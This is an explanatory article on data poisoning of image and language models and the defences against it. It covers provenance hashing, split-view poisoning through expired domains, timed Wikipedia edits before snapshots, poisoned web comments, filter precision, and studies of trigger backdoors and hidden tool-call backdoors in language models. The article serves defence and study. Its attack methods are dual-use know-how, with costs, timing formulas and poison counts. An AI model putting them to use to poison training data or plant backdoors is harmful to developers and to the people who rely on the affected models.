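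Unlearning takes less compute than retraining because it adjusts the existing model to reduce the influence of chosen examples. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that unlearning recovered much of the accuracy a CIFAR-10 classifier had lost to flipped labels, even when up to half the training examples were poisoned. However, the researchers knew which examples to unlearn, and they report accuracy for the whole test set, so one class could still be failing.

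*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. Unlearning may still be accurate enough to identify suspicious data, as in poison forensics, because that only requires checking whether unlearning the data makes the failure stronger or weaker.

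A language model developer can also prepare for such failures before training. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to identify the dataset responsible for a response. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the developer can make the model refuse to give answers based on it, without retraining. This could limit the harm while the developer prepares a replacement, but it doesn't restore correct answers.

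## What can provenance records prove about training data?

A developer who wants to remove a poisoned source has to know which examples came from it. That information is part of each example's provenance. For a picture captioned "dog", a provenance record might support three claims:

- The picture and caption haven't changed since a certain moment.
- They came from a named source.
- The picture shows a dog.

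Cryptography can support the first two claims but not the third. If a supplier captions a picture of a cat "dog" and signs the result, the signature will be valid even though the caption is wrong.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer can check whether a file has changed by computing its hash again and comparing it with the one recorded earlier.

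A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many examples into one. The developer hashes each example, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The table shows a dataset of four examples in which an attacker changes the third caption from "a cat in a garden" to "a dog in a garden". The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

| What the developer hashes | Before | After |
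|---|---|---|
| Example 1: "a dog on a sofa" | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Example 2: "a red car" | b27c | b27c |
| Example 3: "a cat in a garden" | 81d4 | **e05b** |
| Example 4: "a castle at dusk" | 5c6e | 5c6e |
| Hashes of examples 1 and 2 | a913 | a913 |
| Hashes of examples 3 and 4 | 47f0 | **d28e** |
| Root | 6be1 | **1c97** |

The new caption changes the example's hash and every hash above it, including the root. A developer who kept only the old root would know that the dataset had changed. With the whole old tree, they could follow the mismatches down to example 3.

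The tree also makes it easy to prove that one example belongs to a dataset. For the original example 3, the developer supplies the example and two hashes, 5c6e and a913, and anyone can recompute the root. According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), such a proof needs log₂ n hashes for a dataset of n examples. For 400 million examples, that is 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it includes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a tree that hashes each example together with its label, source and licence, so changing any of these changes the root. But if an annotator had labelled a cat "dog" before the developer built the tree, the root would match until someone corrected the label. An insider who can replace both the data and the stored root can also hide a later change, so the developer should publish the root or give a copy to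 someone else.

To support the claim about the source, a supplier can digitally sign the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes such tools as a way to ensure that data comes from an authentic source and that nobody tampered with it in transit. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the data. That person may be a thief, or an honest supplier whose annotators made mistakes.

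### When images change behind a fixed list

LAION-400M's list of links and captions can still match its hash even if the images behind the links have changed. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the people who built the dataset and the people who download it later see different images. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset. In COYO-700M, that is about 75,000 images.

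Domains can expire before anyone has used the dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains also needs people to download the images afterward. To see how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on the purchased domains, and if at least half of that address's requests to the purchased domains were for that dataset. By this standard, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

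They also searched for signs of past attacks by looking for domains whose images and owner had both changed. In CC3M, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. They examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found no sign of an attack. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed at least slightly, so a changed image alone is weak evidence of an attack.

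### Choosing domains by caption

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who picks domains by caption could cheaply get enough images of one concept. For each of ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name. All the domains together cost at most $1,000.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each class, they replaced the 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated picture and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model classified the chosen picture as the attacker wanted for 60% of the classes, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

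This attack targets a single picture, but an attacker who wanted a generator to fail on "apple" could use the same domains to serve many different pictures of, say, shoes. A thousand such image-caption pairs might not be enough to poison a model trained from scratch on the whole dataset, because Shan and colleagues' results suggest that a common concept could need almost 20,000. Fewer than 1,000 can be enough to poison a model update, but they have to be in the update's training data. A developer who drew 100,000 random pairs from LAION-400M would get 0.25 poisoned pairs on average. The attack is more dangerous for a developer who selects pairs by topic, because a collection of fruit pictures could include most of the poisoned pairs.

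### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues call their attack on Wikipedia snapshots "frontrunning". English Wikipedia takes its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the process takes nearly a day. Several programs each work through a block of articles in order, at about the same speed every time. An attacker can therefore estimate when a program will reach article i:

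predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of article i in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

These predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the actual time, which was itself uncertain by about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to make an edit within an hour of the snapshot. About 32% of the reversions in their data took longer than an hour.

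Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, after allowing for edits that come too late or that moderators revert in time. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Rate limits and bans would make attacks on this scale unlikely, but an attacker targeting one drug or company would need to edit only a few articles.

Wikipedia could take snapshots of its articles in random order. If moderators need 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, malicious edits made at a random time would miss the snapshot for 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.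 Neither defence helps much with an edit that moderators don't recognise as malicious.

### Why resized images fail the hash check

A dataset's maintainer can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its link and caption. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. The maintainer has to compute the hashes before an attacker buys a domain that hosts an image, because a hash computed from the attacker's replacement would let that replacement pass the check.

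When Carlini and colleagues first examined these datasets, only two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had cryptographic hashes of their images, and nearly all the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes. LAION-5B also came with hashes, but they covered only the text of each link and caption, so they couldn't reveal a changed image.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, published image hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program, an option to check the hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

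Strict hash checking can discard much of a dataset because websites often resize, crop or recompress their images, which changes a file's hash even when the picture looks the same. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the links still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would therefore discard 62% of the images still available, most of them presumably harmless.

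A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes an image, so checking against one would keep more resized images than checking against a cryptographic hash. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful defence.

Developers still build datasets from lists of links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, is also a collection of links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding 100,000 images of the Incidents1M dataset from its published links and labels. The download program replaced each dead link with another from the list and rejected partial files and error pages. An intact image with the wrong content would presumably have passed these checks.

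### Newer evidence on expired domains and web comments

According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox found that people re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. One group controlled more than 10,000 domains and had spent an estimated $7 million on expired names. This suggests that an attacker could buy domains in large numbers, though it isn't evidence of data poisoning, because the group wanted the domains' existing visitors and reputation. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) argues that securing web-scale datasets needs to become a priority.

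An attacker may not have to buy anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison that an attacker posts as comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in a language model's training data by multiplying three numbers:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had comments.
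- 71.9% of the comments were still in the text after software had extracted it from the page.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters that developers use.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. A real attacker could have a lower success rate, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and some sites may require an account or block automated posts.

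In one experiment, language models trained on text that favoured one company over a rival learned the preference, but instruction tuning weakened it. A model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15% of the original effect.

Hashes can't prevent this attack, because the poisoned comment is already on the page when the crawler first saves it. The source record is also misleading, because it lists the respectable website where the comment appeared rather than whoever posted it.

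### Finding and removing poison by source

Source records are more useful for finding poison when auditors combine them with the audits and tests from earlier sections. An auditor can group the examples of one concept by domain, supplier or collection date and look for groups with unusually many errors, just as auditors of labelled data can compare annotators. Some datasets already include the necessary information. For example, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu, a large text dataset, includes the exact link and collection date of each passage.

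For linked images, it also helps to know when each domain last changed owners. Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on domains that expired after the dataset was built. Suppose a dataset has 240,000 pairs for "dog", and an attacker has bought expired domains that host 1,000 of them. If the 0.71% share also holds for the dog images, the auditor has about 1,700 images to review. About 59% of these would be poisoned, compared with 0.4% of all the dog images.

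The auditor can get ownership dates from domain registration records, as Carlini and colleagues did, but a domain can change hands for many innocent reasons. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for malicious re-registered domains in companies' network traffic. A dataset developer might be able to adapt it to decide which domains to review first.

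Once the auditor confirms that a source is bad, the developer can remove everything from it, including poison that looks normal. *MONET* (2026) shows how simple this is. Its developers removed stock photographs from a pool of 121.1 million images by searching the links for the names of stock photo companies. The search found 225,389 images from one Shutterstock domain. Most of the images from two other companies, Unsplash and Pexels, had no watermark, so they would have been hard to identify by sight.

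A developer can also remove individual files known to be bad. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION removed links to suspected child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B. LAION compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links, and removed 2,236 links without opening the material. Developers could share hashes of known poisoned files in the same way. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that a minor change to an example gives it a different hash, so an attacker could get past such a list by resizing each image.

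Removing data by source works poorly for sites where millions of people upload pictures. Deleting everything from a photo-sharing site to remove one malicious account's images could also remove much of the clean data for a rare concept. For such sites, the provenance record would have to include the account as well as the domain.

### How complete are today's records?

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces the origins of public datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's manual audit of 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations. People often repackage datasets and leave out details, so the auditors had to trace each one back to its original sources, sometimes through a series of websites, papers and code repositories.

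Much of the recovered information was missing from the datasets' own documentation. Only about a quarter to a third of the datasets had licences that ruled out commercial use, but over 80% of the content in each medium came from sources with such restrictions. A developer who relied on a dataset's licence alone wouldn't have known about the restrictions on its sources. Repackaging a dataset can remove a licence condition, so it can also remove the name of a supplier who later turns out to be malicious.

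*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the Initiative's tools to select datasets from recognised public-domain sources and exclude text written by models. This kind of audit can rule out whole datasets with unclear origins, but it doesn't check individual labels or show whether a file has changed since the audit.

C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies, attaches provenance records to individual files. An image with C2PA "content credentials" carries a signed record, which can include a hash of the image, the camera or software that produced it, and later edits. If someone alters the pixels without updating the record, the hash no longer matches the image.

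Content credentials have limited use against the attacks in this literature. A valid credential can show that a picture of a cat came from a particular camera, but it doesn't cover the caption, which in a web dataset usually comes from the surrounding page. An attacker who alters a photograph with Nightshade can also delete its credential. Many websites delete credentials by accident when they resize images, so a developer who rejected every image without one would lose most of the images on the web.

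A dataset's maintainer could instead sign a manifest, a file that lists the hash, caption, source and collection date of every example. Later changes to the examples or their captions would then be visible. Dahme proposes a similar signed pipeline. A committee at the standards organisation OASIS, with members including Microsoft and Red Hat, is developing a cross-industry standard for data provenance.

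### Proving which data a model was trained on

A signed dataset doesn't prove that anyone used it to train a particular model. The training software may have changed the labels in memory, as in the *(A)iSpy* attack, or the developer may have added other data. A proof of training data is meant to rule out both possibilities.

Some of these proofs use zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the dataset and model without revealing them. As *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it, a valid proof then shows that the developer knows a dataset from which the agreed training algorithm produces that model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a version in which auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the hidden data. An auditor might count the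 "dog" examples from each supplier this way, without seeing them.

These proofs take too much computation for large models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite one system that needs just under a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters, whereas modern models have billions. Their own method is cheaper because it checks only a random sample of the updates:

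1. At each update, the software records a hash of the training batch, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running values it uses to adjust the parameters), and short fingerprints of the parameters before and after.
2. It links these records in a signed chain, so that nobody can change one without breaking those that follow.
3. It repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the recorded data really produces the recorded change in the parameters.

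The parameter fingerprints make it hard to slip in extra training between two recorded updates. If the software repeats each update with probability p, and k updates used false data, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a verifier checks a random 1% of training updates, the chance of checking at least one false update is 63% when there are 100 false updates and 95% when there are 300. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Checking 1% of the updates almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison the model effectively. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

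In these tests, the undeclared data was spread evenly over the training run. An attacker could try to fit it into fewer updates. With only 10 false updates, the formula gives a 9.6% chance of detection, though so few updates might not have the effect the attacker wants. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program to sign the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer can't forge the program's behaviour.

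A proof like this should expose the *(A)iSpy* attack, because the labels in the training batches would differ from those in the declared dataset. It wouldn't expose poison already in the declared dataset. The user also needs to know that the model they are using is the one in the proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a public commitment to the model can prevent a company from passing an audit with one model and then switching to another.

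### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to manage how they collect and label training data, and to consider where it comes from. The data must be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15(5) requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes a technique, so a provider could comply without using hashes or signatures. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

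Under the EU AI Act, an image generator is usually not a high-risk system, but it may count as a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires providers of such models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's template asks most providers to name the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content. An expired domain with a few hundred dog pictures would probably not be on that list.

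The records behind many public datasets would not help much in meeting these duties. In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) checked 29,000 dataset descriptions on two dataset-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Zenodo, for a responsible maintainer, a statement of origin and a way to trace the data. Descriptions often had some of this information, but complete records were extremely rare. On Hugging Face, datasets that developers had used to train models were better documented than the rest, but few had complete records.

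## Why is it hard to run these checks on web-scale data?

When provenance records are missing, a developer has to look for poison in the data itself. Image generators learn from hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs, and a few hundred poisoned pairs can damage one concept in a model update. At this scale, a check that works well on a small test set may flag far more clean pairs than anyone could review, or cost more to run than training the model.

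### Filters when poison is rare

The alignment filter that Shan and colleagues tested had 89% recall on dirty-label poison and a false positive rate of 10%. On a million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, it would flag 267 poisoned pairs and about 100,000 clean ones. About 0.27% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned, so a reviewer would have to open about 375 of them to find one poisoned pair. The published precision is much higher, at 91%, because about half of the test data was poisoned.

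The effect of the mix is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones. With recall r and false positive rate f,

odds among flagged pairs = (r / f) × odds in the dataset.

For this filter, r / f is 8.9. That ratio should stay about the same on other data if the clean pairs are similar.

| Where the filter runs | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
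|---|---:|---:|
| A test set that is half poison | 10% | 90% |
| 300 poisoned pairs among 240,000 for one concept | 24,000 | 1.1% |
| 300 among 1 million | 100,000 | 0.27% |
| 300 among 600 million | 60 million | 0.0004% |

Published precision figures may not be comparable. Shan and colleagues' alignment and high-loss filters both caught 47% of Nightshade poison with a 10% false positive rate, but their reported precision was 63% and 73%. Two filters with the same recall and false positive rate have the same precision on the same mix of data, so these figures imply that about 27% of the pairs were poisoned in the alignment test and 37% in the high-loss test.

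Suppose a filter catches 89% of the poisoned pairs in a dataset of 600 million. For half the pairs it flags to be poisoned, it can flag at most one clean pair in 2.2 million. Confirming such a low rate takes a very large test. If a detector flags none of n clean examples, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that flags none of 10,000 clean images could therefore still raise about 180,000 false alarms among 600 million.

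### How many pairs would someone have to open?

Instead of using a filter, a developer could pay people to look at random pairs. Suppose the poison is visible, such as a cat captioned "dog", and makes up a share p of the pairs. The number of checks that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

With 300 poisoned pairs among 600 million, an inspector would need about 6 million checks, which would take 8,300 hours at five seconds each. If the inspector knows which concept to check, and that concept has 240,000 pairs, about 2,400 checks are enough, which would take a little over three hours. Repeating this for each of the 22,833 concepts in LAION-Aesthetic's vocabulary would take about 55 million checks.

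The last figure is too high, because more than 92% of the concepts have fewer than 240,000 pairs. An inspector who checks a random 1% of a concept's pairs has about a 5% chance of missing all 300 poisoned ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Doing this for every concept means checking about 1% of the dataset, or 6 million pairs, if each check counts for every concept in the caption. Sorting the pairs by concept therefore saves little unless the inspector has a reason to suspect a particular concept, which a class-by-class test of the trained model can provide.

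These numbers change if the attacker needs more poisoned pairs. In training from scratch, Nightshade needed poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the related clean pairs. At that rate, an attacker would need 4,800 poisoned pairs for a concept with 240,000 related clean pairs.

| What the inspector checks | 300 poisoned pairs | 4,800 poisoned pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random pairs from all 600 million | 6 million | 374,000 |
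| Pairs for the attacked concept | 2,400 | 150 |
| The same number for each of 22,833 concepts | 55 million | 3.4 million |

If 2% of a concept's pairs are poisoned, about 150 checks within that concept are enough to find one, whatever the concept's size. Sorting by concept is therefore worthwhile for rare concepts. An attacker targeting a concept with 10,000 pairs would need to poison only 200 of them, and finding one of those by sampling the whole dataset would take 9 million checks.

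The 2% figure comes from poison that people can't see when they inspect the data. Plain dirty-label attacks are visible and need several times as much poison, so they are easier to find than the table suggests.

### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

A well-known experiment on language models seems to contradict the idea that larger datasets are harder to attack because the attacker needs more poison. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant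 to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

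Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

All these attacks were backdoors, and none made a model fail on an ordinary topic. A likely reason the results differ is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. In the earlier formula for the share of wrong images, m / (n + m), n is the number of clean examples that teach the model something else about the same prompt. For "dog", n grows with the dataset, but for a made-up trigger it stays near zero however much clean text the developer adds. Neither research group tested this explanation directly.

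The two patterns have opposite effects on inspection. For a concept assumed to appear in 0.04% of captions, the table gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example.

| Examples in the dataset | Poison at 2% of the concept | Checks needed | Fixed amount of poison | Checks needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 800 | 374,000 | 250 | 1.2 million |
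| 600 million | 4,800 | 374,000 | 250 | 7.2 million |
| 5 billion | 40,000 | 374,000 | 250 | 60 million |

Inspection takes the same effort at any scale if the number of poisoned samples must grow in proportion to the clean data. If a fixed number is enough, the inspector's work grows with the dataset while the attacker's stays the same.

The figure of 250 does not apply to all backdoors either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a language model issue hidden tool calls (requests to other software). No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the backdoor usually took hold, and a larger clean dataset did not prevent it. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models often misbehaved without the trigger too, much as Dahme's sound classifier did.

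More complicated behaviour may require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% produced a backdoor that worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. Even in the smallest training set, which had 15 billion tokens, a rate of 0.01% is 1.5 million poisoned tokens, more than three times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Each setting had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

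Attacks without a trigger are closer to class-targeted poisoning. Graf and colleagues ran their experiment with text favouring one company at several poison rates and model sizes, which allows a rough comparison:

- A model with 65 million parameters saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the company rose by 9.5 percentage points.
- A model with 709 million parameters saw about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points, although it had trained on 11 times as much clean text.

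This suggests that a roughly constant amount of poison can work without a trigger if the clean data contains little on the same question. There may be few web pages about whether Citroën is better than Renault, whereas a large image dataset has hundreds of thousands of pictures of dogs.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) attacked facts that clean text does cover. They continued training eight language models on data that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. In a separate run, one model scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a copy trained on true statements. But the models had learned the correct capitals before the attack, and Tian and Rizoiu didn't vary the amount of clean data, so the result, like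 Nightshade's attacks on model updates, doesn't show how much poison an attack on a full training run would need.

### How much planted text reaches a training set?

Much of the poison that people put on the web never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimate a 0.13% chance that poison in web comments does. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances that the text gets through each step from posting to filtering.

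To estimate how much poison survives extraction and filtering, researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with poison averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the pages that reached the first filter, 28.8% passed its rules on length, repetition and symbols. The language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% passed all three. The rate was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, for pages with their original comments. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short false claim in the comments has little effect on whether a page passes.

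The 3.4% estimate for the share of pages where an attacker can post may be too high, because it counts every page with comments. At most 23% of those pages let people post without an account. An attacker limited to them would have to comment on about 820,000 pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Better wording may not help the attacker much, since the survival rate didn't rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds.

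HalfLife can also rule out a poisoning route. Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, they found no text written by an advertiser.

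Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, gibberish remained in only 1.2% of documents, but false claims in ordinary prose remained in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects better against the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested than against false statements about a chosen topic.

### Poison Fountain

Some people are already trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners configure their servers to send AI companies' crawlers to it, so the crawlers collect its output. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before and, citing a source of The Register, that its members work for major US AI companies. The project's statement of purpose, quoted in a Hacker News thread titled *Poison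 Fountain*, begins "We agree with Geoffrey Hinton", referring to the AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers.

The best evidence of its reach is in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service. Three people checked 322 of the responses and found errors in 68% of those, such as invented facts, reversed logic and calls to functions that don't exist.

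Zhang and colleagues then searched the Common Crawl archive and found that it had stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain between January and June 2026. They also ran Poison Fountain's output through rebuilt versions of the filters used to build four public datasets. The table shows how much passed.

| Dataset whose filters they rebuilt | Poison Fountain | Unfiltered real data |
|---|---:|---:|
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
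| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |

The real web text scored lower partly because only 28% of it was in English. Graf and colleagues based their estimate on one set of filters, and the wide range for poisoned text shows that the estimate may not hold for other developers.

Most of these filters check the form of a text, such as its punctuation. Zhang and colleagues built pages of meaningless generated text, and 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. They also searched 443 million FineWeb documents and found at least one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages.

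They didn't train a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown. Fourteen documents is far fewer than 250, and Poison Fountain's errors cover many subjects, while Souly and colleagues' documents all taught the same response. Poison Fountain looks more like an attempt to make models worse in general than a class-targeted attack. StarCoder2 takes its code from software repositories, so faulty code on a web page wouldn't enter its training data unless someone uploaded that code to a repository, which a tool called Slopinator already does automatically.

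### Ordinary errors and changing data

A wrong caption doesn't prove an attack. Suppose 5% of "dog" captions are wrong for innocent reasons. An inspector who opened 2,400 pairs, looking for any of 300 poisoned ones, would find about 120 honest mistakes and three poisoned pairs. The three would stand out only if the inspector noticed that they all showed cats. If 2% of the "dog" pairs were poisoned, 150 checks would turn up about seven honest mistakes and three poisoned pairs, and the pattern would be much easier to see.

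The captions in web datasets usually come from alt text, a description that browsers display only when an image fails to load. An attacker can therefore mislabel pictures without most visitors noticing, so visitors are unlikely to report the errors.

Poisoned data can look cleaner than real data. Zhang and colleagues found that 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code tried to load software components the researchers couldn't identify, compared with 10.0% of the code in The Stack, a large public collection. Language models also aren't yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers. When six models looked for errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human reviewers was 0.92.

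Concept-frequency monitoring did badly in Shan and colleagues' tests, and it would also miss a small attack on a larger dataset. If a random sample of the web contains 240,000 pairs for a concept, another sample of the same size would typically contain several hundred more or fewer, so 300 poisoned pairs would not stand out. An extra 4,800 pairs would be far too many to attribute to chance, but a popular film could easily add that many.

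The poison also changes. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and the service generates a new response to every request, so a list of hashes of known poison would be useless against it.

### The cost of computing

Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on graphics processors and cost $600,000, or $4 an hour. At that price, running a check that takes one second per image-caption pair on 600 million pairs would cost about $670,000, more than the training itself, while a check that takes a hundredth of a second would cost about $6,700.

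The size of web-scale datasets favours alignment scores, which need only one run of a fairly small model per pair, over asking a large multimodal model whether each caption is accurate. Methods that compute a gradient for every example need about as much computing as one pass of training over the dataset. Neighbour checks such as TraceGuard also have to store a representation of every image and caption. If each representation consists of 768 two-byte numbers, 600 million pairs take up 1.8 terabytes. Comparing every pair with every other would take 180 quadrillion comparisons, so developers use approximate searches, which can miss some neighbours.

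A developer can save money by running a cheap filter first and an expensive one only on the pairs it flags. If each filter has 89% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, together they flag only 1% of the clean pairs, but their combined recall falls to 79%. In practice, their errors probably aren't independent, because both may flag a clean pair with an unusual caption.

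The attacker needs much less computing time. Shan and colleagues needed an average of 94 seconds on one graphics processor to make a Nightshade image, so 300 images take less than eight hours and 4,800 take about five days.

Model updates are easier to check. For an update with 100,000 new pairs, the one-second check takes 28 hours on one processor and costs about $110. If 300 of those pairs are visibly poisoned, inspecting about 1,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A few hundred poisoned pairs also do the most damage in an update, so it makes sense to check new data more thoroughly than a developer could afford to check the whole collection.

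### Datasets that outsiders can't see

Most of these checks need access to the training data, which many companies keep private. SDXL's developers, for example, had trained it on an internal dataset by 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't disclose what they collect or store. The researchers therefore searched Common Crawl, and nobody outside those companies knows how much of Poison Fountain's output the companies have. Outside auditors of a model trained on private data can only test what it produces.

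Publishing a dataset also creates a risk, according to Graf and colleagues, because open projects reveal their sources and release their filtering tools. An attacker can then test poison against the same filters before posting it. Models trained on less common languages may also be easier to attack, because a given amount of poison makes up a larger share of the available text.

### Has anyone confirmed real damage?

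There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of class-targeted poisoning that damaged a deployed image generator. The closest known case is the attack on VirusTotal's ransomware labels described in NIST's taxonomy.

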